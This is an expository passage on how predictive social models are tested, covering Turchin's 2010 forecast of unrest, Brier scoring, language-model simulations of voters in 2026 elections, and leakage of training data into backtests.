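These tests show that simple models can predict average behaviour in new laboratory games much better than a constant prediction can, even when the payoffs differ from those used in calibration. The tests give less support to the models' account of individual behaviour. Rossetti and Hilbe (2023) similarly conclude in *Direct reciprocity among humans* that evolutionary theories of cooperation describe well the situations in which people cooperate, but have difficulty predicting which strategies people use when the length of the game is uncertain. They also warn that laboratory findings do not easily extend to real life, where reciprocity is harder to measure.

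One obstacle is that the models need numbers that an experimenter sets but that people rarely know outside experiments. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder could calculate the safety margin because they knew g, l and δ exactly. Nobody knows them for the trenches, for example. A modeller who estimates them after seeing how people behaved is back-fitting, even if the learning rule did very well in a held-out test.

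Participants in the learning study's experiments could also see exactly what their partners had done. Outside the laboratory, a partner whose delivery is late may have acted in bad faith or been delayed by the weather. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder note that people seem to use more complex strategies with longer memories when actions can go wrong, but that there were too few experiments of this kind for a similar analysis. Their model also does not include any information about the players, although other research found that groups of more intelligent people were more likely to cooperate.

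Behaviour can change with the setting even inside a laboratory. Ert and colleagues compare several games in which the second player can reject an unequal division, which lowers both players' payoffs. In one earlier study, 45 percent rejected a division of 8 to 2. In another with the same proportions, only 9 percent did, and in two similar games in Ert and colleagues' own experiment, 7 and 3 percent did. They suggest that the difference came from the other games in each session. Participants in the first study faced four similar games that all favoured the first player, while those in the other studies faced a wider mixture. A model given only the payoffs of one game would miss this effect, and people outside a laboratory have a lifetime of other dealings that could affect their choices.

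Nay and Vorobeychik hope that models like theirs will eventually help to design policies, such as programmes that encourage villagers to maintain a shared water supply. A fair test would estimate the costs and benefits of maintenance in several villages, publish a prediction for each before a programme begins, and compare the results with a baseline such as the previous year's rate of maintenance. The villagers' trust in one another would need a separate measure, since people may maintain a pump because they trust their neighbours, fear a fine, or need the water for their own household.

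## A forecast of American unrest published in 2010

In February 2010, the journal *Nature* published a one-page letter by Peter Turchin, a biologist who had turned to the mathematical study of history. Turchin wrote that "growing instability" was likely in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. When protests over the police killing of George Floyd spread across America in 2020, *Time* and *The Economist* celebrated him for predicting the unrest.

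On the four-grade scale, Turchin's forecast is a prospective prediction because he published it before anyone knew the outcome. But he published only the prediction in 2010, and the full model behind it appeared three years later.

### Pressure from workers, elites and the state

Turchin's forecast drew on structural-demographic theory, which Jack Goldstone had proposed to explain the English Civil War and other early modern upheavals. The theory separates triggers, such as a police killing, from pressures that build up over decades. Its supporters try to forecast only the pressures. Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, describes three of them:

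- Wages fall behind economic growth, for instance because there are more workers than jobs. Ordinary people become poorer relative to the economy, and a larger share of output goes to the elites.
- More people then become rich or gain credentials and compete for a limited number of high positions. Turchin calls this elite overproduction. Some of the losers turn against the established order.
- The state runs up debt and loses the public's trust.

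The model consists of equations for whole groups, with no simulated individuals. It combines the three pressures by multiplying them into a political stress index:

index = (1/w × u × a) × (1/ε × e/s) × (d × D).

The first bracket covers the general population: w is the relative wage (workers' pay divided by economic output per person), u is the share of people living in cities, and a is the share aged 20 to 29. In the second bracket, e is the elites' share of the population, ε is their average income divided by output per person, and s is the number of government employees per inhabitant, a proxy for the supply of posts. In the third, d is the national debt as a share of yearly output and D is the share of people who distrust the government, which for the United States is the proportion who tell the Pew Research Center that they trust the government in Washington only some of the time or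 never.

Turchin had no direct series for elite numbers or incomes, so he calculated both from wages:

yearly change in e = 0.1 × (1 − w)/w, and

ε = (1 − 0.5w)/e,

where 0.5 is roughly the share of the population that works.

Suppose the relative wage drops from 1 to 0.8 and stays there. If elite numbers start at 1 on an arbitrary scale, they grow by 0.1 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.025 a year and reach 1.5 after 20 years. Over the same period, debt rises from 40 to 60 percent of output and distrust from 50 to 60 percent. The terms u, a and s stay the same, so they can be left out.

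| Part of the index | Start | After 20 years | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population (1/w) | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 times |
| Elites (e/ε) | 1/0.5 = 2 | 1.5/0.4 = 3.75 | 1.9 times |
| State (d × D) | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 | 1.8 times |
| Whole index | 0.40 | 1.69 | 4.2 times |

The index more than quadruples even though no input changes by more than half, because the increases multiply. Only relative changes in the index are meaningful. It has no natural unit, so a value of 1.69 does not correspond to any particular number of riots.

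### The record behind the theory

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, list about twenty crises that researchers have studied with structural-demographic theory, from ancient Rome to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They accept that Goldstone's first tests had "an element of circularity", because he had used the same data to construct the theory, but say that most later studies used new data. Those later studies are held-out tests, though in nearly all of them the researchers already knew the outcome and fitted a separate model to each country. The list also consists almost entirely of crises, so it cannot show how often pressure builds up without causing one.

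Turchin's model of the American Civil War shows how much freedom a modeller has. He modelled four northeastern states and held the government component of the index constant because the government had no fiscal crisis. The calculated index stayed low until about 1840 and rose sharply in the 1850s, as the theory requires, but only two of the theory's three pressures varied.

Turchin first tried to explain twentieth-century real wages by output per person alone, which accounted for 73 percent of their variation. Adding the balance between labour demand and supply raised this to 93 percent, and adding the minimum wage, as a stand-in for attitudes towards workers, raised it to 98 percent. He then chose a five-year delay so that the modelled wages stopped growing when the real ones did. The curve also followed smaller rises and falls that he had not tried to match, which is some evidence in its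 favour.

The index has a poorer record in the years before the forecast. Turchin could calculate it only from 1958, when the surveys of trust began, and it started to rise after 1980. American riots had peaked in the late 1960s, before that rise, and stayed rare until 2010 while the index climbed. Turchin and Korotayev attribute peaks in unrest around 1870, 1920 and 1970 to a 50-year cycle that is not part of the theory. They also regard the index as a leading indicator of violence, but do not say how far in advance it rises. Anyone who used the rising index in 1990 or 2000 to forecast growing unrest over the next ten years would apparently have been wrong. But the index rose much faster after 2000, so a backtest with different starting years might still show that it pointed specifically to the 2010s.

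### What happened after 2010

Turchin and Korotayev tested the forecast with the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which contains counts of political events drawn from news reports. They used its counts of anti-government demonstrations, defined as peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people, and riots, defined as clashes of more than 100 people involving physical force. Their data covered 1946 to 2018, so the Floyd protests did not affect the result.

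In the United States and the United Kingdom, the yearly numbers of both rose about tenfold after 2010. There were also increases in France, Italy and Spain. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because its unification in 1990 complicated the comparison. In all five countries, violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years before the forecast. Turchin did better than someone who had extended that trend and predicted continued calm. He also did better than the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose 2011 book argued that violence was in decline, although Pinker's argument covered murder and war as well as riots.

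Riots outnumbered demonstrations during the 1960s peak in American unrest, but after 2010 peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots. A similar change occurred in Britain. Mostly peaceful unrest fits the forecast's phrase "growing instability" but is a weaker match for a theory about revolutions and civil wars.

Another problem is that the counts ignore the size of events. One reader of Turchin's blog found it suspicious that the line was flat around 2003, when there were huge protests against war. Turchin and Korotayev checked the archive's riot figures against Turchin's own database of American political violence, and the broad trends agreed. But that comparison stopped in 2010, so it did not test the accuracy of the figures for the decade of the forecast.

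The evidence is weakest for western Europe. No structural-demographic model of the United Kingdom appeared until 2017, and Turchin and Korotayev had none for France, Italy or Spain. The rise in unrest in those countries supports Turchin's forecast, but it does not test a model, because none existed for them when he made the forecast. Even for the United States, Turchin and Korotayev compared the forecast only with unrest. They did not check whether wages, elite numbers and distrust had followed the model's projections for 2012 to 2020, which would have tested the mechanism more directly.

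### Other routes to the same forecast

A reader could have made the same prediction from the dates of earlier peaks alone. In his 2010 letter, Turchin noted the peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970 and wrote that "another could be due around 2020". *Dynamics of political instability in the United States, 1780–2010* (Turchin, 2012) later described the evidence, a collection of 1,590 riots, lynchings, terrorist attacks and similar events. Turchin and Korotayev say that the forecast rested on the structural model alone, and that counting the years since the last outbreak is the wrong way to forecast the next. But both methods predicted more unrest, so the outcome cannot show which is better.

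Before 2020, the blog Overcoming Bias said the 50-year pattern was enough to "mildly raise" its author's expectation of unrest around 2020. The longer waves in Turchin's data seemed to point to the decades around 2040 instead, though two centuries of American history contain few such waves. According to Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019), Turchin's combined indicators of unity, prosperity and equality were best around 1820, worst around 1900, and then improved.

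Davies (2023), in *Peter Turchin's empty prophecies*, argues that Turchin "lucked out", since the United States was already under strain in 2010 from the financial crisis and political polarization. The objection has some force, because unrest was so low by then that it had little room to fall, and a severe recession is an obvious reason to expect protests. Earlier peaks had come at different times in different countries, but after 2010 all five followed much the same path, which suggests a shared cause. The index leaves out influences from abroad. Turchin and Korotayev acknowledge that modern countries are too closely connected to be independent cases, so the five successes may amount to little more than one.

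If unrest had an 80 percent chance of rising if the theory was sound and a 40 percent chance if it was wrong, the forecast's success would raise a reader's confidence in the theory from 20 to 33 percent. These numbers are guesses, but a chance much below 40 percent is hard to defend for so broad an outcome.

The number of competing forecasts also matters. *Nature* had invited a range of experts to say where their fields would be in ten years, and Davies complains that few people remembered this when they hailed Turchin as a prophet. Neither Davies nor Turchin counts how many people predicted more unrest and how many predicted less. Turchin says he has published predictions throughout his career, so a fair assessment would also need a list of those predictions.

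Turchin responds to talk of prophecy by saying that he makes scientific predictions, whose purpose is to test theories. He told VICE that the events had validated the theory "rather than me". In *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020* (Turchin, 2020), he says that he already had a fully developed model when he wrote the letter, but published it later because the letter had to be very short. That is plausible, given that he had been gathering American data since about 2006. But readers have no dated copy of the 2010 model, and the published version uses data up to 2012.

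The people who judged the forecast a success were its author and another leading supporter of the theory. Outside tests of the theory are rare. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field. Of the 35 mainly about structural-demographic theory, only two set out to test it, and one of those was Turchin and Korotayev's assessment. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos write that one forecast, "however accurate, cannot validate a research program".

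### A version with numbers

Others can score a forecast only if its author states the outcome, place, period, data source and the result that would count as a failure. The 2010 letter gave a place and a rough period, but the period later shifted. Turchin and Korotayev assessed the years after 2010, while Turchin has since described the forecast as being about the 2020s. Counting a rise in either decade makes the forecast more likely to succeed. If unrest has a 40 percent chance of rising in any one decade, it has a 64 percent chance of rising in at least one of two, assuming the decades are independent.

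The distinction between pressures and triggers makes it even harder to show that the forecast failed. During the 2020 protests, Turchin (2020) wrote that the unrest could "subside tomorrow, or escalate". If the 2010s had been quiet, a supporter could have said that the pressures were present but no trigger had occurred.

Turchin removed much of this vagueness in January 2017, after several people challenged him to give numbers. In *A Quantitative Prediction for Political Violence in the 2020s*, he predicted that the United States would have more than 100 deadly incidents of political violence in five years, and more than five deaths per million people. He wrote that the theory was wrong if violence did not exceed these thresholds by 2025, unless politicians listened to him and introduced reforms.

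| | 2010 letter | 2017 blog post |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Growing instability" | Deadly political incidents, and deaths in them |
| Threshold | None | Over 100 incidents and over 5 deaths per million in five years |
| Place | United States and western Europe | United States |
| Period | The next decade | By 2025 |
| Stated probability | "Likely" | None |
| Data for scoring | Not named | Turchin's own database |

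In *Revisiting a 2017 Prediction*, Turchin (2026) reports that the latest five-year count had "just exceeded 100 events" and concludes that the prediction came true. He does not mention the second threshold, five deaths per million people, which would be 1,700 deaths in a country of about 340 million. With little more than 100 incidents, each would have had to kill about 17 people on average. The second half of the prediction therefore failed, unless a few incidents were extraordinarily deadly.

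The first half of the forecast was also less bold than it looks. When Turchin published it, a reader pointed out that most recent events in the database were rampage shootings, and estimated from a separate list of mass shootings that there were already about 70 in five years. In 2026, Turchin found that violence started by individuals dominated the new peak, which he called an interesting new observation. This is also a problem for the theory, because an angry population led by frustrated elites should produce riots and rebellions more readily than lone gunmen. In 2017, Turchin had told another reader that political instability was group-based violence and had different causes from violence between individuals.

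Other sources support the claim that political violence has increased. Outside the Beltway's *American Political Violence Highest in Decades* cites figures from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which put attacks and plots against the American government at their highest since at least 1994. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, regards the fear of political killings as one of many panics over rare events. Both can be right, because a hundred incidents in five years, or 20 a year, is very few for a country the size of the United States even if it is far more than before.

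### Scoring a stated probability

Turchin never said how likely he thought either outcome was. Had he done so, anyone could have calculated a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (probability − result)².

Lower scores are better. If "likely" in the 2010 letter meant 80 percent, and unrest rose, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If unrest had not risen, the score would have been 0.64. A forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

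The score rewards honesty. Someone who really believes that an event has an 80 percent chance expects to score

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

by saying so. Claiming certainty would raise the expected score to 0.20, because of the one time in five when the event does not happen.

Suppose that, in the 2017 prediction, Turchin had given each threshold an 80 percent chance of being passed, and that violence had passed the first but not the second. His scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64, for an average of 0.34, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by giving both a 50 percent chance. But he had warned in the same post that the number of deaths was unstable because one large attack could cause a spike. If that had led him to give the second threshold a 40 percent chance, its score would have been 0.16 and his average 0.10.

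A good score on one or two forecasts can still be luck. In *Multipath Forecasting* (2021), Turchin proposed producing sets of scenarios with probabilities, as weather forecasters do. In 2026, he announced that his team was adapting the theory to twelve more countries and would publish a prediction for each.

These predictions will test the theory best if they differ between countries, since a worldwide wave of protest would make a forecast of rising unrest come true everywhere. Suppose the model gives six countries under high pressure a 90 percent chance of more unrest and six under low pressure a 20 percent chance. Unrest then rises in five of the first six and one of the others. The average Brier score is

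(5 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 0.64 + 5 × 0.04) / 12 = 0.14.

A forecaster who knew only that unrest would rise in half of the countries, and gave each of them 50 percent, would score 0.25.

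## Voters simulated by language models, tested on past surveys and on the 2026 Senate elections

Election forecasts avoid most of the problems that made Turchin's forecast hard to score. The outcome is a number, the date is known in advance, and officials who had no part in the forecast count the votes. Researchers and polling companies have begun to forecast elections by simulating voters with large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word. That text may include the results of past elections, so a simulation can match an old result because the model was trained on it.

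### How a language model stands in for a voter

In silicon sampling, a researcher writes a persona, a short description of a person, such as a 52-year-old woman in Ohio who attends church weekly, supports neither party and did not vote in 2024. The researcher gives the persona and a survey question to a language model and records the reply. Because the model assigns a probability to each possible next word, the researcher can also record a 52 percent chance that this voter picks the Democrat, instead of a single answer. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) explains that repeating this with many personas gives a set of responses similar to those a pollster would collect. The simulated voters do not interact, unlike the language-model agents in the Aragón network game.

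The personas have to resemble the population. For Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, researchers interviewed 2,000 American adults and wrote a persona for each one from characteristics such as race, age, education and party. Another method uses a post-stratification frame, a table that estimates how many people have each combination of characteristics. The simulated result is then

Democratic share = sum over all groups of (group's share of voters × chance that its members vote Democratic).

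In an invented state with three groups, the calculation might look like this:

| Group | Share of voters | Simulated chance of voting Democratic | Contribution to Democratic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 35% | 95% | 33.25% |
| Republicans | 40% | 5% | 2% |
| Independents | 25% | 52% | 13% |
| All voters | 100% | | 48.25% |

In the simulation, the Democrat loses by 3.5 points. If 62 percent of independents actually vote Democratic, the Democrat wins by 1.5 points, and the simulation will have predicted the wrong winner despite being right about the three-quarters of voters whose party nearly determines their choice.

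### Success on elections from 2012 to 2020

Lisa Argyle and five co-authors published the best-known early success in 2023. They used GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. For each respondent, they wrote a first-person backstory from up to ten characteristics, including race, age, ideology and party. GPT-3 then completed a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for". The table shows the Republican candidate's share of the two-party vote:

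| Election | Survey respondents | GPT-3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 1.3 points |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 4.5 points |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 6.0 points |

The simulated choices also matched individual respondents' choices about 90 percent of the time, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. But the backstories included party and ideology, and assuming that everyone votes for their own party would also predict most people's choices correctly. GPT-3 did poorly on respondents who leaned towards neither party, especially in 2020.

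GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could include the results of the 2012 and 2016 elections and many articles about which kinds of people had voted for whom. GPT-3 could therefore get the same score by inferring how a person with a given background would vote or by reproducing what had been written about such people.

The 2020 election is a cleaner test, and it produced the largest error. Assuming that the survey would show the same Republican share as in 2016 would have given an error of 6.5 points, so GPT-3 did only slightly better than a "no change" baseline. GPT-3 still matched individuals to parties well, but this was easier because Donald Trump was on the ballot again and most people vote for the same party each time.

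Later work found a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, the simulated results came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or lower-profile questions, they were off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters constantly publish figures on approval and party support, so a model could have learned the usual answers. The less familiar questions may also have been harder for other reasons.

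### Why scores before and after the cutoff mislead

Leakage of the outcome is hard to rule out because nobody can read everything a language model learned from. Researchers usually check for it by backtesting the model on events from before and after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. They suspect leakage if the model does better on the earlier events.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, showed that this comparison is uninformative. They scored five leading models on forecasting questions that were settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no model could have read the outcomes. They divided each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier scale after adjusting for how well a crowd of forecasters had done, so the usual check would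 have wrongly flagged all four.

The reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the period around its cutoff, and this knowledge becomes less useful as time passes. An event's date therefore affects both how much the model can properly know about it and whether the model could have read the outcome. A backtest reveals only the combined result:

observed error = honest error − help from leakage.

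Suppose a model's average Brier score is 0.15 on events before its cutoff. Without leakage, the score could still be 0.15, or it could be 0.25, in which case leakage lowered it by 0.10. Scoring more questions would measure the 0.15 more precisely but would not show how much leakage affected it. Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out leakage either, because the model might have done worse on the earlier events without it.

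Even partial leakage can distort a score badly. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves a forecast part of the way from its value without the leak towards the actual outcome. Suppose a model without leaked information would give a Democrat a 40 percent chance, and the Democrat wins. Its Brier score would be 0.36. If leakage moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70 percent, the score falls by three-quarters, to 0.09. Moving it only three-tenths of the way cuts the score by about half. The distortion is greatest for outcomes that surprised forecasters and received heavy coverage, such as election upsets.

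### What a clean control adds

Information from outside the backtest can separate leakage from legitimate knowledge. One source is a second model whose training ended before any of the events being tested, such as an older model from the same family. This control cannot have read the outcomes, so any change in its score between the two periods must have other causes. The following Brier scores are invented:

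| | Events before the tested model's cutoff | Events after it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Clean control | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.04 |

Judging by the control's score, a difference of 0.04 would have appeared without leakage. The remaining 0.02 is the estimated improvement from leakage, so the tested model's adjusted score on the earlier events is 0.16.

The control can be less accurate than the tested model, but its performance without leakage has to change by the same amount as the tested model's between the two periods. A control too weak to use recent news might show a difference of only 0.01, which would raise the estimate of leakage to 0.05. Researchers cannot fully check the assumption of equal change, because they never observe how the tested model would have done on the earlier events without leakage.

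Zhang and Stadie tested their methods on pairs of similar models after planting leakage in one model of each pair. The methods detected the planted leakage and found none in the other model. When the researchers applied the methods to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage at a cutoff. Five other models had done better before the cutoff than after it, but the methods found no significant leakage in them at the cutoffs tested. Some backtests may therefore be more trustworthy than the usual before-and-after comparison suggests.

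A model that can search the web has another source of leakage. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split models' written reasons for their forecasts into separate claims, estimated how much each claim affected the forecast, and checked when it became public. They used 827 questions that were settled after the cutoffs of all three models they tested. Without search, less than 1 percent of the reasoning, weighted by its influence on the forecast, relied on information that became public after the assigned forecast date. With a search tool restricted to earlier pages, the share was 17 to 19 percent, because some pages carry the wrong date and others change after publication. The method examines only written reasons, so it could miss remembered outcomes that influence a forecast without being mentioned.

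### Fourteen Senate races

An election's result cannot leak into a forecast made before the election. In November 2026, G. Elliott Morris, Benjamin Leff and Peter Enns reported a test using such forecasts for Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people. The test covered 14 competitive U.S. Senate elections.

The researchers adjusted a post-stratification frame with 21 million cells to match the 2024 election results and the Pew Research Center's 2026 figures on party identification. They then drew 1,000 personas for each state from the frame, and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol supplied the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. They froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and later compared them with polling averages from the same date.

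| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin (root-mean-square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error with the average lean removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error is again the square root of the average squared error. Its square equals the squared lean plus the squared variation around that lean, so the third row can be calculated from the first two. About two-thirds of the difference in squared error comes from the simulation's stronger lean towards Republicans. The simulation was only slightly worse at predicting how the races differed from one another.

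Fourteen races are too few to show that this smaller disadvantage is real. If the errors follow a bell curve, a typical error calculated from 14 races is uncertain by about a fifth, or roughly a point. Much of the larger lean may also reflect a single mistake about the national mood, repeated in every state. The number of winners predicted correctly is an even weaker measure, because coin tosses would call nine or more of 14 races correctly about one time in five.

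The election returns were preliminary figures from 5 November, two days after the vote. Late counting could change the errors but probably not the ranking. If the remaining votes moved every margin one point towards the Democrats, the typical errors would be about 9.0 and 7.0 points.

The researchers also compared the simulated voters with the CNN Voter Poll's estimates for different groups. The simulation usually got the direction of differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but underestimated their size. Its largest errors were for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. A persona contains few clues to how such people will vote, and a mistake about them can decide the forecast, as the invented state shows. They may also be the most likely to depart from the voting patterns in a model's training text.

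Verasight benefits if simulated respondents do badly, and Morris also publishes polls with the company. A firm that sells simulated respondents might have designed the simulation differently and gotten a better result. Verasight's method is public, so other researchers can try to improve it, but they would need a new election to test a version adjusted to match the 2026 results.

The simulation also depended on surveys of real people. Its frame used Pew's figures on party identification, and GPT-6-sol may have learned from earlier polls. *AI polls are fake polls* argues that silicon sampling "produces no new data" and is simply a model, while a poll is mainly meant to find out what people currently think. This would be a fair objection to replacing polls altogether even if the simulation had won, but a simulation informed by recent polls could still make useful forecasts.

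### A House forecast that leaned the other way

In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), mainly at the University of Amsterdam, used simulated voters to forecast the 2026 elections to the House of Representatives. They gave the simulated voters biographies, memories of important events and, in some cases, recent news, then asked them whether they would vote and for whom. They used a statistical model to turn the answers into national and district estimates.

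The simulation put the Democrats 18.7 points ahead, compared with 8.7 points in the polling average. Jonaitis and colleagues warned of a persistent leftward bias and did not claim to have shown that the method is accurate. The published summary compares the forecast only with polls, which suggests that they wrote it before the vote.

The Democrats won by more than the polls indicated. King (2026), in *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate*, gives a provisional national vote of 56.1 percent to 42.4 percent, a margin of 13.7 points. The simulation therefore overestimated the margin by 5.0 points, and the polling average underestimated it by the same amount. Montanaro and Conley (2026), in *The midterms were the largest win for either party in 50 years*, put the margin at 14 points, which would make the simulation slightly more accurate than the polls. About half of the simulation's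 apparent leftward bias was an error in the polls.

This result is weak evidence that simulated voters can match polls, because a single national margin is only one observation. The average of the two forecasts, 13.7 points, would have been exactly right by King's figures, but choosing to average them after seeing the result would be back-fitting.

Morris (2026), in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did*, attributes most of the polls' error to pollsters' assumptions about who would vote, since the people they interviewed seemed politically representative. A simulated survey also needs assumptions about who will vote, so more realistic personas would not correct this error unless they also predicted turnout better.

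The Senate forecast leaned towards Republicans by 5.7 points, while the House forecast for the same election leaned towards Democrats by about 5. The two simulations covered different contests and used different methods, so comparing them does not show why they leaned in opposite directions. But the difference makes it hard to correct simulated surveys by assuming that language models always favour one party.

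### Opinions are harder to simulate than party loyalty

Elections should be a favourable case for silicon sampling, because party loyalty predicts most votes and elections receive heavy coverage. In September 2026, the Pew Research Center compared simulated respondents with high-quality polls on a wider range of opinions. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to answer some questions almost unanimously. Pew, like Verasight, surveys real people, but it is a non-profit.

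The Pew simulation exaggerated the differences between groups, while the Senate simulation made them too small. The way researchers record the answers could produce either result. Suppose 60 percent of one group and 40 percent of another support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If every persona gives its group's most likely answer, support becomes 100 percent in the first group and zero in the second, a gap of 100 points. If researchers instead average the probabilities from a model that is unsure about both groups, they may get 53 and 47 percent, a gap of 6 points.

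*Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) compared 18 language models with a large American election survey. It found weaknesses in the simulated subgroups, and results that were severely sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Simulation is often promoted as a way to study small groups, since real surveys rarely include enough people from them. A simulation can supply a thousand personas from any group, but if they all share the model's mistake about that group, adding more only makes the wrong answer look more precise.

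### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

Language models have done better at predicting the results of experiments. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, describes a 2024 study in which Hewitt and co-authors had GPT-4 predict how treatments would change people's answers or behaviour in a wide range of social science experiments. GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of the effects, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have recalled their results from published reports.

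The effect measured in an experiment can be easier to predict than an election result because a simulation's errors can cancel out. Suppose 50 percent of people support a policy after reading a neutral text and 58 percent after reading a persuasive one. A simulation that gives 62 and 70 percent is wrong by 12 points both times but predicts the eight-point effect exactly. An election forecast has to predict the level of support itself, so the same error would remain. The experimenter also tells the model exactly what changes between the two conditions, while voters may respond to events missing from the prompt.

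Other studies have extended this work, though with less protection against leakage. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, predicted the outcomes of 276 experiments from the economics literature with 78 percent accuracy. The predictions were less reliable for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. The models' training data could have included reports of many of these experiments. The 78 percent should also be compared with a suitable baseline, because journals tend to publish results that confirm a hypothesis. If the researchers' hypothesis was right in 70 percent of the papers, always predicting that it was right would be 70 percent accurate.

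Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, gave a model extra training on individual answers from past experiments, then tested it on studies left out of that training. Their full collection contained 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. The extra training brought the model's predicted answers 26 percent closer to people's. Both versions had learned from the same original text, so any published results memorized from it would have helped both. The improvement is therefore better evidence of a general gain in skill than the model's accuracy alone, though some of the omitted studies may have closely resembled ones used in training.

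*Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, late November 2026) used simulated participants to repeat three foreign-policy experiments that Kertzer and co-authors published in 2022. One tested whether people take more risks when a choice is described in terms of lives lost instead of lives saved. The simulated participants decided alone, as equal members of a group, or as advisers to a leader.

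In all three experiments on individuals, the simulated and human results agreed on whether there was a positive effect, a negative effect or no clear effect. In groups, the simulated and human effects had the same direction in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11 percent of the time, and the six comparisons used only three treatments. Kertzer and co-authors had also found that discussion did not significantly reduce the biases seen in individuals, so a baseline prediction that groups would behave like individuals might have done just as well. Leakage is also possible because the experiments were already public.

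Zhu and colleagues propose using simulations to choose which treatments to test on people. They also combined simulated answers with small human samples, which can correct the simulation's errors. For example, if the simulation predicts an effect of 10 points but overstates it by 4 points in the human sample, the corrected estimate is 6 points. In their tests, adding simulated answers to an unrepresentative human sample sometimes gave better estimates than the sample alone.

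### What each kind of test permits

Researchers who put language models into agent-based simulations often use much weaker tests than these. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed this work and found that many studies relied only on subjective judgements that the agents were "believable". They sort methods of checking a model by whether these use evidence from outside it and whether they depend on somebody's judgement:

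| | Judgement | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evidence | People try to tell simulated answers from real ones | Researchers compare the output with real data |
| The model alone | Researchers watch the simulation for odd behaviour | Researchers change the settings and measure the effect |

Larooij and Törnberg argue that even the most rigorous studies failed to establish operational validity, which means that a model is accurate enough for its intended purpose in the situations where people will use it. Their literature search ended in March 2025, so it does not cover the 2026 tests. But the definition helps to decide what a successful test permits, because the required accuracy depends on the use:

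| Successful test | Use that it supports |
|---|---|
| People find the answers believable | Writing realistic examples or trying out a questionnaire |
| The simulation matches past surveys that the model may have read | Checking that the method can reproduce familiar patterns |
| A backtest remains accurate after comparison with a clean control | Forecasting similar questions, if the control is well matched |
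| The simulation predicts unpublished experiments | Choosing which treatments to test on people |
| Repeated election forecasts, frozen in advance, do as well as polls | Forecasting similar elections with the same method |

Accurate forecasts would still not show that a simulation represents the reasons people vote or cooperate. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language-model agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the common payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Every persona described the same strategic, payoff-maximizing player, but some were written as prose and others as a list or table. Changing only the format altered the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in one model and by 1 point in another.

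A researcher who had tried only one format could have found a setting that matched human cooperation and attributed the result to strategic reasoning. Ye and colleagues therefore recommend testing simulations more thoroughly when they are used to support stronger claims. A simulation used to suggest a hypothesis needs to give similar results with more than one prompt and model. A simulation used to explain behaviour needs wider tests of its agents, their memories and how they interact, and a simulation used to guide policy needs the most testing.

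## Whether social simulations should be required to predict

A simulation can forecast an election without representing how voters decide. Modellers also disagree about simulations that represent how a society works but cannot forecast what it will do. In *Why Model?* (2008), Epstein defended such simulations by listing sixteen reasons other than prediction to build a model. They include explaining, which he calls "very distinct" from predicting, as well as guiding data collection, training practitioners and revealing the main uncertainties.

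Epstein also points out that anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using a model whose assumptions are hidden. Writing the model down lets other people check its assumptions and see how changing them affects the results. This is a good reason to build simulations, whether or not their forecasts come true.

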